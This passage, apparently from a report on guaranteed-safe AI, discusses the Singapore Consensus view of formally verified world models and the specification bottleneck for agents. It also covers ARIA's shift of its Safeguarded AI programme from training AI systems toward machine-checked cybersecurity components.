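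*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, takes a middle position. It includes both methods among the routes to guaranteed safety, along with building large systems from smaller verified parts, but describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

Critics who concentrate on world models may underrate how hard it is to write the specification. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for agents. On one benchmark, only about 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models will probably do better, but the network cases support the concern, since in several of their most instructive failures a verifier would correctly check an incomplete requirement.

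ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which was to receive £18 million. The *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation* (2025) had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to plan that work. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and that the agency now sees more value in broadening its mathematical tools than in training specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and the updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as example applications.

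The current funding call is for cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to the difficulty of world models. The change moves the programme towards software, where the state is digital and the rules are written down, as in the network cases with the strongest checks. Teams will use AI to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and must state the threats and assumptions that each proof covers. ARIA will have a separate team attack every verified system, which could expose assumptions that don't hold.
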